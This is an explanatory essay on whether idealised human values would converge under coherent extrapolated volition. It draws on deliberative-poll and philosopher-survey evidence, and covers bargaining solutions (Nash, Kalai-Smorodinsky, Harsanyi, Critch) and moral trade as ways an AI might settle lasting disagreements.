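Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on subjectivism, which in its simplest form is the view that one outcome is better than another, from your point of view, if you prefer it. On this simple version, the future cannot match everyone's values, since people prefer different things. For example, each person cares more about avoiding their own hunger than a stranger's.

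A more careful subjectivist would appeal to what an idealised version of you would prefer, as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does. Idealised people might agree if there were a single correct way to idealise them. But someone who doubts that morality has objectively correct answers has little reason to think there is an objectively correct way to reflect. If people each reflect in their own preferred way, the results depend on many choices that neither facts nor logic can settle.

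To show how many questions people would have to agree on, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that two people both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing and understand wellbeing as pleasure. This is far more agreement than most people expect from moral philosophy. Yet the two would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including experiences no human has ever had. Shared human preferences give little guidance here, so the two might want to fill the universe with quite different things, and each might think the other's choice would waste nearly all of it. People who do not start from utilitarianism have further questions to settle, such as whether anything matters besides wellbeing and how to weigh different goods against one another.

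People may also differ in how they reflect. Some may care more than others about removing inconsistencies. When a strong intuition conflicts with a simple theory, people may disagree about which to give up. They may find different arguments persuasive, and differ in how far they are willing to move from their current values. Carlsmith's two readers ended with different values after an even smaller difference, the order in which they read the same books.

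Moorhouse and MacAskill question the common view that shared human nature would lead humans to converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They find it less plausible than either extreme, in which all kinds of mind converge or not even humans do. If something about the world draws minds towards the right values, it should draw non-human minds too. If nothing does, the psychology that humans share is too imprecise to bring them all to one detailed view.

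How much this damages CEV depends on how precisely people have to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the possible value, so even a small difference in ideals would lose an enormous amount of it. If so, the disagreement between the two utilitarians matters a great deal. But both would object to paperclips, and both would want an AI to cure painful diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument gives strong reason to doubt that reflection will settle what an AI should do with vast resources, but much weaker reason to doubt that it will reveal some things nearly everyone wants. They expect more from trade among people who continue to disagree.

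### Doing without the assumption

Leibo and colleagues think much alignment research relies on what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They call it an axiom by analogy with geometry, where Euclid's assumption about parallel lines gives the geometry of a flat plane and other assumptions give equally consistent geometries of curved surfaces. They suggest that one can likewise work on AI safety without assuming convergence, and they propose to treat disagreement as permanent.

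Leibo and colleagues cite CEV as an example of this assumption. They borrow the blogger Scott Alexander's distinction between "mistake theory", which treats disagreement as the result of error, and "conflict theory", which takes differences of interest and value to be real, and they call CEV a mistake theory. This is only partly right, since Yudkowsky allows for wishes that never converge and tells the AI not to act on them. Their other objection still applies. Where extrapolated wishes do agree, CEV gives them priority over what people say they want now, and Leibo and colleagues fear that this could become coercive towards anyone whose outlook does not fit the designers' idea of good reasoning.

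They also question the boundary between factual and moral disagreement. Communities differ in what they accept as a good reason to believe something. Some rely on repeatable experiments, others on sacred texts, the judgement of elders or agreement reached in discussion. Suppose a member of group A hears that medical trials have found bodily alteration safe, but trusts an elder who calls it harmful. An AI has to decide whether a better-informed version of this person would accept the trials. If it decides they would, it imposes a standard of evidence that the actual person rejects. Otherwise, imagining that the person "knew more" no longer settles the dispute about health.

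Leibo and colleagues separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that stem from incompatible values, and they recommend courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise for the latter. An AI could follow that advice and still extrapolate a little, correcting mistakes where people share a standard for recognising them. Leibo and colleagues are confident that deep disagreement will last because some disputes do not seem to go away when people have more education, information and time to think. Researchers have directly studied whether disputes persist under these conditions, at least on a small scale.

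### What happens when people deliberate

In September 2019, an experiment called America in One Room brought a national sample of 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Participants read briefings that gave the best arguments for and against 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. They privately rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after deliberating. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions but did not take part in the weekend.

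On 26 of the proposals, Republicans and Democrats began far apart, with many people at opposite ends of the scale. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. The researchers found statistically significant movement on 19 proposals, including one that both parties ended up favouring. On all 26, people who began at 0 or 10 moved closer together significantly more than their counterparts in the control group. The control group matters here because people at the ends of the scale can only move inwards, so their movement alone would prove little.

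Sometimes one party's views changed more than the other's. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. Sometimes both parties turned against a proposal. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%, and Republican support fell from 15% to 5%. Participants also rated the other party more warmly on a "feeling thermometer", by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans.

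The parties still kept roughly three-quarters of their original distance. In the published figures, the average gap across the 26 proposals fell from about 3.9 points before the weekend to about 3.0 after it. On the other 21 proposals, where the parties had been less polarised, they moved significantly closer in only five cases.

Fishkin and colleagues report that some of the changes also faded, though participants' voting intentions still differed sharply from the control group's more than a year later. A PolicyEd teaching page (2022) includes a question for students about why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". Stanford FSI's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports that a later event in the series, on democratic reform, again moved participants towards cross-party agreement.

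Discussion can also drive people apart. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization", which builds on earlier studies of small groups, predicts that people who already lean the same way will lean further after talking. As Fishkin and colleagues summarise it, members of such a group mostly hear arguments for their own side, and they compare themselves with the others and shift their views to match. A 2011 study by Magdalena Wojcieszak found that people with extreme views became more extreme on several questions. The Dallas organisers tried to block both mechanisms by balancing the arguments, mixing the groups at random, taking no votes and keeping the final answers confidential.

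For CEV, the contrast matters more than either result, because an AI that models people growing up together must decide who talks to whom. If it models A's members mostly talking among themselves, it may predict that they become more opposed to B. If it models mixed groups with a moderator, it may predict that they soften. Some of the convergence or divergence it reports would then come from how it grouped people. The AI could not avoid this problem by modeling people who receive facts but don't discuss them, because in earlier deliberative polls that separated the two, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

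The Dallas results also cannot show which source of disagreement shrank, because the researchers asked about policies, and people can change their minds about a policy without changing any basic value. Some Democrats who turned against a national minimum wage of $15 an hour worried that it ignored differences between local economies, which sounds like a change of belief about consequences. On immigration, participants talked about undocumented relatives and acquaintances, which may have changed their beliefs, their sympathies or both.

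### People who reflect for a living

Professional philosophers have had years to reflect, and they still disagree about ethics. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey from late 2020 that 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed. Respondents could endorse more than one answer. On the main theories of right action, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology (which centres on duties) and 31% consequentialism, the family that includes utilitarianism. Moral realism had 62% support and anti-realism 26%. Philosophers also disagreed about what makes a life go well, the question that divides the two imaginary utilitarians. On that question, 53% chose a list of objective goods, 19% the satisfaction of desires and 13% pleasure or other experiences.

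Some of the questions are close to the dispute between groups A and B. Human genetic engineering was considered permissible by 64% and impermissible by 20%. On the environment, 42% favoured a human-centred ethics and 51% favoured one that is not human-centred. Respondents agreed more on some other questions. About three-quarters opposed capital punishment, and a similar share would refuse to enter an "experience machine" that offers a pleasant simulated life.

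Philosophers seem to have come no closer to agreement over long careers. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of people who took part in both their 2009 and 2020 surveys, and support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points. The largest shift was 5.9 points, towards refusing to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. These are net figures, so they don't show how many people changed their minds in opposite directions. Specialisation made little difference on at least one practical question, since 49% of specialists in normative ethics favoured vegetarianism or veganism, against 45% of all respondents. Seventy percent of respondents thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

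The respondents are not representative of humanity, or even of philosophers. About 80% identified with the analytic tradition, the main one in English-speaking universities, and men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely than others to respond. Philosophers also have professional reasons to defend distinctive positions. But their shared training should make agreement easier, so their disagreements are some evidence that study and argument alone do not remove differences in values.

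CEV depends on what people would want with far more knowledge, more capable minds and perhaps another fifty years of growing up together. Philosophers' disagreements today are not evidence about that. Nick Bostrom, whom Moorhouse and MacAskill quote, compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. If he is right, their failure to agree may show only that the questions are too hard for human brains. The Dallas voters are no better as evidence that people would agree. Their views moved closer together over four days, but they kept many of their false beliefs and all of their ordinary limitations, and views that converge at first may still diverge later.

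No experiment can show whether idealised people would agree, because there are none to study. An AI could test its predictions about smaller changes, for example by forecasting how the Dallas participants would answer after their weekend and comparing the forecast with their questionnaires. It could not run the same check on a prediction that A and B would agree after fifty years. If that prediction was wrong, a designer who had relied on it would have no fallback unless the design also gave the groups a way to settle their differences.

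## How bargaining settles on an outcome

Groups A and B may still want different things after years of reflection. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, describes the settlement they might then reach. The mathematician John Nash gave the theory its modern form. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he asked what two people should expect to get when they could cooperate in several ways but disagree on which is best.

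### The parts of a bargaining problem

A bargaining problem starts with the feasible outcomes, which are all the results the parties could bring about together. For A and B, these are all the ways of dividing control over the land and over the rules on bodily alteration. The parties can compromise even on something that can't be divided, by drawing lots for it.

Each party also has a utility for each outcome, a number that shows how good the outcome is for that party. The points in the two-group example can serve as utilities if they describe which gambles the groups would take. A's 8 points for the land then mean that A would be as happy to get the land for certain as to take an 80% chance of getting its way on both matters and a 20% chance of getting its way on neither. Nash took this way of measuring utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows how strongly each party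 feels about different outcomes, but we still cannot compare A's points with B's.

The remaining part is the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the talks fail. Suppose a court would then split both matters evenly, giving each group 5 points. Both would prefer the exchange in which A takes the land and B decides about bodies, which gives each of them 8. But A could also ask for some say over bodies. A could gain up to 2 more points this way and B could lose up to 8, so B would lose four points for each point A gained. A could raise its own score to 8.75 before B fell to 5 and had no reason to sign. B could make the same kind of demand about the land. Many settlements are therefore better than the disagreement point for both groups, and the groups still have to choose one.

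### Nash's solution

Nash looked for a settlement that would meet certain conditions. In present-day terms there are four:

- No other feasible outcome is better for both parties.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, the parties gain equally.
- Measuring one party's utilities on a different scale makes no difference to the settlement.
- If some outcomes become unavailable but the settlement is still possible, it remains the settlement.

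Only one rule meets all four. The parties settle on the feasible outcome that makes this product as large as possible:

(uA − dA)(uB − dB)

Here uA and uB are the parties' utilities from the settlement, and dA and dB are their utilities at the disagreement point. Each bracket is one party's gain from settling.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Under the rule, Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Jack also handed over his hat, Bill would gain 14 and Jack 3. The gains would still add up to 17, but the product would fall to 42. The hat would raise Bill's gain by a sixth and cut Jack's by two-fifths. Because the rule depends on proportions like these, the scale of each person's utilities doesn't matter.

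Nash's proof starts with the outcome that has the largest product of the parties' gains. He chooses each party's scale so that its gain there is 1. At every other feasible outcome, the gains must then add up to 2 or less. If they added up to more, the parties could hold a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and otherwise the first one, and the product of their expected gains would rise above 1. Nash then considers a larger, symmetrical problem that contains all these outcomes and in which the gains still never add up to more than 2. By the first two conditions, its solution gives each party a gain of 1. Removing the extra outcomes restores the original problem and leaves that solution available, so by the last condition it is still the solution.

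With a disagreement point of 5 each, the exchange gives A and B 8 each, so the product of their gains is 3 × 3 = 9. If A insisted on 8.5, B would get 6, and the product would be 3.5 × 1 = 3.5. The Nash settlement is therefore (8, 8).

Nash's solution describes two idealised bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of what the other wants. AI researchers have nevertheless taken up the mathematics. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists bargaining formulas among the ways to align a model with groups whose preferences conflict. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies what happens when developers keep retraining a model on synthetic outputs selected by people with different preferences. Nobody makes or refuses an offer in this process, but under certain conditions the model's eventual mix of outputs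 matches a weighted version of Nash's solution, in which some preferences have more influence than others.

### When failure means a fight

Suppose there is no court, and a failure to agree leads to a fight. The winner decides both matters and gets 10 points, while the loser gets nothing. Each group therefore expects 10 points times its chance of winning. At even odds, the disagreement point is (5, 5), as it was with the court, and the settlement is again (8, 8).

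If A has a 70% chance of winning, the disagreement point is (7, 3). The exchange would give A a gain of only 1 and B a gain of 5, so A is in a position to ask for some say over bodies as well. B has 8 at the exchange and loses four points for each point A gains above 8, so B gets 40 − 4uA. The product of the gains is

(uA − 7)(40 − 4uA − 3) = (uA − 7)(37 − 4uA)

This product is zero when uA is 7 or 9.25. It peaks halfway between, at 8.125, which leaves B with 40 − 32.5 = 7.5. The settlement is (8.125, 7.5). A gets the land and either one-sixteenth of what it wants on bodies or a one-in-sixteen chance of deciding that matter alone.

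If A has a 90% chance of winning a fight, the disagreement point is (9, 1) and the product is (uA − 9)(39 − 4uA). The product is zero when uA is 9 or 9.75, so it peaks halfway between them, at 9.375, which leaves B with 2.5. A now gets the land and eleven-sixteenths of its way on bodies. A would no longer agree to the exchange, which gives it 8, because fighting gives it an expected 9.

The groups' values and the feasible outcomes are the same in all three cases. Power affects the settlement through the disagreement point, which depends on what each group could expect without a settlement. The settlement stays at (8, 8) as long as A's chance of winning is between 32% and 68%, because any further gain for one group would mean a loss four times as large for the other. Above 68%, each extra percentage point takes a quarter of a point from B and gives A only a sixteenth of a point. Whether B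 should regard such a settlement as fair is a separate question. Drawing lots instead of fighting to decide who rules alone would give the groups the same disagreement point if the odds were the same.

A party can also have the advantage because failure would hurt it less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* describes Richard Braithwaite's example, in which Luke and Matthew compete for a limited resource. Open conflict is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew. Matthew can therefore threaten conflict to get better terms, and three leading bargaining solutions all give him the larger share. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to cover threats. When threats can affect the outcome, each party has a reason to improve its fallback, or damage the other's, before talks begin. A nation negotiating over a shared AI could do this by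 working on a rival system, even if it would rather not deploy one.

### Why rivals may prefer a settlement

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies this reasoning to two factions racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce wild animals' suffering, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each faction has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could then remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists value least, while keeping some of every kind. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this compromise at about 60, more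 than the 50 it could expect from the race.

Tomasik also works out a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. If the possible compromises lie on a simple curve, Nash's rule gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. The welfarists get much less than they would at even odds, but more than the 20 they could expect from the race.

Bargaining also benefits factions that want to avoid risk. Someone who only wants one immortal copy of herself has little use for the rest of the universe, so she would much rather have a small guaranteed share than a small chance of everything. Tomasik compares this to buying insurance. Even factions that don't mind risk can trade if they need different resources. For example, a faction that makes paperclips could take planets with iron and carbon and leave the stars to one that needs their energy to run pleasant simulations.

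Both sides also lose something by fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two people who can either divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with equal chances of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If one had a 90% chance of winning, fighting would gain that person $70 on average and lose the other $10, so they could still find a split that both preferred. IGCC (2025), in an essay on the causes of war, concludes that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is. In the two-group example, if fighting took one point from each group, the settlement at 70% would return to (8, 8).

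These arguments don't apply to every agent. For example, an agent might think the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of the available matter would give this agent only a quarter of the value of having it all, so it would prefer a 50% chance of getting all of it. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Factions that want entirely incompatible things and don't mind risk also gain nothing from compromise, except avoiding the losses from a fight.

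A weak faction may do better to wait if it expects to grow. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering should not settle early for small concessions, but admits that holding out can backfire. For example, Groupon refused a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

The larger difficulty is keeping the agreement. Fearon argues that rational states go to war mainly because they hide information from each other and because they would have reason to break their promises. A faction that gains sole control of a powerful AI no longer needs its rivals' consent, and Tomasik calls for urgent research on how compromises could survive in such conditions. Rivals could instead build one AI together and have it carry out the settlement from the start, but each would need to be sure that the AI would do so.

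### Sharing the gains in proportion

Under Nash's rule, a party can lose when its options improve. Suppose failure to agree would leave groups A and B with nothing, and the rule settles on scores of (8, 8), with a product of 64. Then someone discovers a way to give A everything it wants, a score of 10, while B still gets 7.5. Whatever score A insists on, B can now do at least as well as before. But the new outcome has a product of 75, so the rule selects it and B falls from 8 to 7.5.

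In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced the last of Nash's conditions with one that rules out such losses. Their solution is the efficient outcome at which each party achieves the same fraction of its largest possible gain, meaning the most it could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point. In the example, the most each group could get is 10 both before and after the discovery, and each gets 8 both times. This protects B, but A gains nothing from a discovery that could have given it 2 more points while taking half a point from B.

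The two rules can also give different weight to power. When A has a 70% chance of winning the fight, A could get at most 9.25 and B at most 8.25, so their largest possible gains are 2.25 and 5.25. The highest fraction of these gains that both can achieve at once is about 63%, which gives a settlement of roughly (8.42, 6.32).

| A's chance of winning | Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai and Smorodinsky |
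|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (5, 5) | (8, 8) | (8, 8) |
| 70% | (7, 3) | (8.125, 7.5) | (8.42, 6.32) |
| 90% | (9, 1) | (9.375, 2.5) | (9.375, 2.5) |

At 70%, A has a reason to argue for Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and B for Nash's. Nalebuff (2019) expects parties to choose the perspective that favours them, and describes a dispute over how to share $5 million in savings with a company 2,000 times the size of Nalebuff's own. Neither group could win the argument by showing that its rule has every desirable property, because every bargaining solution lacks some property that people might reasonably want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares this to Arrow's theorem. A and B might find it easier to agree on a rule before they know their odds. If a designer builds one of the rules into an AI after the odds are known, the choice will favour one group.

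### Adding utilities together

An AI could instead multiply each party's utility by a weight and choose the outcome with the highest total. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this method in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Mongin (1994) states the theorem precisely. Suppose that each individual, and whoever decides on their behalf, chooses among gambles in the consistent way that von Neumann and Morgenstern described. Suppose also that whenever every individual is indifferent between two options, the decision-maker is indifferent too. Then the decision-maker's utility must have the form

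u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utilities, the a's are fixed weights and b is a constant.

The online essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies Harsanyi's theorem to an AI that combines everyone's preferences. If the AI chooses consistently and never goes against a unanimous preference, it has to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. A designer who adds a separate term for equality risks building an AI that makes a choice everyone opposes. According to the essay, equality is good only because people dislike risk, and their utilities already reflect that.

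The theorem does not supply the weights, so somebody has to decide how much one of A's points counts against one of B's. Nash's rule does not require that decision. The economist Amartya Sen raised the deeper objection that utilities describing choices among gambles may not measure how well off people are. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorem's relevance. They start from a utilitarian ranking of risk-free outcomes and assume that it has an extension to gambles that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then leads to a weighted form of utilitarianism.

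With equal weights, the exchange between A and B totals 16, and a complete victory for either group totals 10. The exchange remains best until one group's weight is more than four times the other's. Beyond that, the AI gives the favoured group everything. At exactly four to one, the exchange, the favoured group's victory and every outcome between them tie for best, so no pair of weights makes (8.125, 7.5) the single best outcome. A weighted sum also leaves out the disagreement point. If A has a 90% chance of winning a fight, an AI with equal weights will still recommend the exchange, even though A will prefer to fight.

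A commenter on the essay gives a case in which no weights would help. One agent cares only about having 90% of the universe made into paperclips, and another only about having 90% made into staples. Each has a 30% chance of winning a fight, so both would be better off with a coin flip between paperclips and staples. But an AI that maximises a weighted sum never strictly prefers a coin flip to both of its possible results. The agents could flip the coin themselves and build whichever AI it selected. That would give each a 50% chance, but the fairness would come from their agreement to flip the coin, not from the AI's values.

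### Parties who make different predictions

A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan would make one party better off without making another worse off. Critch shows that if the parties can use lotteries to choose between plans, every Pareto optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, so they could bargain over the weights. But the weights can stay fixed only if the parties share the same beliefs.

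In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. An even split gives each 20. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this deal. The colour does not affect how much either of them enjoys cake, so it gives the robot no reason to favour one over the other.

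Critch proved that any Pareto optimal plan has to settle bets in this way. The machine must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. After each observation, it must multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to that observation. Suppose A and B start with equal weights and are waiting for a medical trial of bodily alteration. B thinks there is an 80% chance that the trial will find it safe, and A thinks the chance is 40%. If the trial finds it safe, B's weight is multiplied by 0.8 and A's by 0.4, which leaves B with two-thirds of the total weight and A with one-third. If the trial finds harm, the multipliers are 0.2 for B and 0.6 for A, which leaves B with a quarter and A with three-quarters. When both parties give the same probability to everything the machine observes, their shares of the weight never change, and the result is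 the same as Harsanyi's.

These shifts can accumulate. With weights of two to one, the machine would still choose the exchange. After three such trials the weights would be eight to one, and the machine would give B control of the land as well as bodies. It seems odd that A's wishes about land count for less because A was wrong about medicine, and Critch grants that the result is counterintuitive. But parties who rule out such shifts give up bets that both want when they make the agreement. A accepts the risk because it expects to gain influence from the trials.

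Pareto optimality does not determine the starting weights. Even a plan that serves one party and ignores the other can be Pareto optimal, so the parties still have to choose among the Pareto-optimal plans, taking their disagreement point into account. Critch's result also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. In practice, A might suspect that B has seen medical evidence that A has not, and offer B more influence over the machine in return for that evidence.

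Extrapolation would deal with the medical dispute before anyone could bet on it. In the discussion below the essay on Harsanyi's theorem, one participant suggests that an AI could estimate probabilities more accurately than anyone else, then do what people would want if they knew its estimates. A would not lose influence over the land through a bad forecast, but it would have to let the AI replace its forecast before the trial produced any results. A group that distrusts medical trials may prefer to take the bet.

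## When different values help agreement and when they block it

Groups A and B are in dispute because they want opposite things, but the exchange benefits both only because they also have different priorities. If they still wanted opposite things but both gave 5 points to each matter, the exchange would be worth 5 to each group, the same as splitting both matters evenly. Under any other arrangement, one group's gain would equal the other's loss. The groups also couldn't both gain by trading if each gave 8 points to the land and 2 to bodies.

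Both groups can gain even when they rank the two matters the same way. Suppose A still gives land 8 points and bodies 2, while B now gives them 6 and 4. If B gets its way on bodies and on a quarter of the land, it scores 5.5, and A scores 6 from the rest of the land. Both do better than the 5 they would get from an even split. Full say over bodies is worth as much to A as a quarter of the land, but as much to B as two-thirds of it. As long as those rates differ and the parties can divide at least one of the matters, some trade will benefit both.

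Extrapolation could therefore bring the two groups' values closer together while leaving them nothing to trade. Reflection might convince both groups that land matters far more than bodily alteration, without changing what either wants done with the land.

### Differences that negotiators can use

Negotiation researchers call a settlement "integrative" if it uses the parties' differences to create gains for both sides. *Dealcrafting* (Lax and Sebenius, 2002) advises negotiators to look for differences that complement each other, although people often assume they should look for common ground. One of its examples is the negotiation between Egypt and Israel over the Sinai, in which the two countries took incompatible positions on where the border should run. The negotiators separated security, which Israel cared more about, from sovereignty, which Egypt cared more about, and agreed on a demilitarised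 zone under the Egyptian flag.

Parties can also trade on differences in patience, attitudes to risk, or concern for appearances. In *Six Habits of Merely Effective Negotiators*, Sebenius describes a large company that refused to pay the asking price for a small technology firm. The company was willing to pay that much, but it planned to buy other firms in the same field and did not want their owners to expect high prices. So the two sides agreed on a modest initial price that they could publicise widely.

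Differences in forecasts can also help people agree. If a seller expects a business to grow and the buyer doubts it, the buyer can pay a fixed sum now and more later if the business does well. The seller values the later payment highly, while the buyer expects it to cost little. Like the bet on the colour of the cake, this deal depends on the parties continuing to disagree about the facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in their Forethought essay that investors with superintelligent advisers might disagree about the future less often. Differences in what people want would give them more lasting reasons to trade.

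### Moral trade

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, applies this reasoning to people who disagree about right and wrong. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering, and she gives only about $100 a year to poverty charities. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she starts giving 1% of her income. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. If Paul had shared her view of animals, he might already have been a vegetarian and had no change of diet to offer her.

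Even people with opposite aims can sometimes trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun-control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one supporting it. Their gifts would cancel out, so they agree to give both sums to Oxfam, which they both like. The deal can still make sense if they disagree somewhat about how well the campaigns work. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each expects the opponent's $1,000 to cancel only $500 of their own, leaving the equivalent of a $500 gift to their cause. Each should therefore prefer the $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

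People have made moral trades with votes. Before the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different states. In 2000, an Al Gore supporter in a safe state could agree to vote for Ralph Nader, while a Nader supporter in a closely contested state voted for Gore. Gore gained a vote where it might affect the result, and Nader kept the same national total, which mattered because he needed 5% of the vote to qualify for federal funding.

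Ord argues that a vegetarian who objects to animal suffering should see some value in another person giving up meat as part of a deal, even if that person has not become any more compassionate, because fewer animals suffer. Societies already threaten people with prison to deter murder, and few moral theories imply that this is wrong because it gives people the wrong reason to refrain. Aristotle also thought that people become just by doing just things, so someone who gives up meat for a deal might come to care about animals after some years.

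Moral trade is nevertheless second-best for the people who make it. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc contrasts it with ordinary trade, in which people benefit from others' different tastes. If you like blueberries, you should be glad that your neighbour prefers raspberries. But Victoria would rather live among people who agreed with her about animals than pay them for their cooperation. Pelc therefore recommends moral trade for the disagreements that remain after people have tried to resolve them.

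### Bargains for a whole society

The philosopher Ryan Muldoon bases a theory of political order on what people can gain from their differences. In *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* (2016), he proposes that citizens bargain over rights and public goods, rather than justify laws by reasons they all share, as many recent theories of the social contract require. They can then agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Everyone has a veto, and each party has to end up better off by its own standards. The bargains are temporary, since people will learn from living under them and may want to renegotiate.

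Scott gives an example in the introduction to a symposium on *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*. A follower of traditional Lakota beliefs may care far more about keeping climbers off a ritual site on Devil's Tower, in Wyoming, at certain times than about the right to evangelise in public. American law on religious freedom generally protects preaching better than rituals on sacred land, and it gives the Lakota no way to trade one for the other. Under Muldoon's model, they could offer the climbers a concession on some other public good.

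Frazer (2017), in a review of *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, objects to putting a price on individual rights. People who try an unusual way of life mostly risk their own welfare, but a society that experiments with rights can injure people who never agreed to it, and may correct the mistake too late to help them. Arnold Farr, a contributor to the symposium, doubts that groups can bargain fairly when past oppression has shaped both their power and their demands. Muldoon answers that an equal veto would push the parties towards a fairer deal. But an equal veto sets the disagreement point by rule, and a group with a 90% chance of winning a fight would first have to accept that rule.

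With enough resources, people who disagree about the best kind of society might not have to share one. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a future close to common-sense ideas of utopia, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, even if the minority was very small. Groups can also share the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create people who are both very blissful and very wise.

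The division of galaxies works because the majority has little use for distant ones. It would fail if both groups valued resources linearly, so that twice the resources were always worth twice as much to them. Each would then want every galaxy for its own purpose, and neither would gain much by trading unless one project could serve both purposes. More people may come to value resources this way as they grow richer and satisfy their more limited wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a bargain struck today could therefore turn out very differently from one struck after everyone is rich.

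### Would opponents accept a deal?

Pelc tested whether Americans would accept trades like Rebecca and Christopher's. In the first of two surveys, in 2024, 2,244 participants imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposite cause. A friend suggested that both give the money instead to a charity the participant had already chosen, which was a children's hospital, an animal shelter or an environmental organisation. Some participants considered donations to the Democrats and Republicans, and others considered donations to groups for and against abortion rights. About 86% accepted the deal over parties and 73% the one over abortion.

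In the second survey, Pelc tried to make the deal less attractive by running it in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, recruiting only Democrats and Republicans (2,139 in total), and having the money go to the conservation of public parks. About 83% still accepted the deal. Strong partisans accepted less often than moderates (78% compared with 88%), but whether the opponent was a moderate or a strong partisan made no significant difference.

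Pelc's formula for the value of a deal helps to explain why strong partisans might hesitate. In simplified notation, each person's utility is

U = γ(own − other) + α(200 − own − other)

where "own" and "other" are the dollars that the person and the opponent give to their parties, γ is the strength of the person's partisanship, and α is the value of each dollar that goes to the parks. If both give $100 to their parties, U is 0. If both keep the deal, U is 200α, however strong their convictions. But someone who secretly gives to the party while the opponent keeps the deal gets 100γ + 100α, which is more than 200α whenever γ is larger than α. In this formula, strong convictions don't reduce the value of a deal that both sides keep. They make cheating more tempting and make it more costly to be cheated.

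Distrust was the most common specific reason for hesitating in the first survey. About 27% of those considering the deal over parties, and 23% of those considering the one over abortion, said they did not trust Taylor to keep it. Moral objections were more common for the abortion deal, where 29% said either that people should not make deals over moral or political beliefs or that they would be betraying their own, compared with 18% for the deal over parties.

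Pelc also told some participants that members of Congress trade votes, expecting this to make the deal seem more normal, but these participants became less willing to make it. The effect was stronger among people who judge actions mainly by duties and rules, and it disappeared among those who judge them mainly by results.

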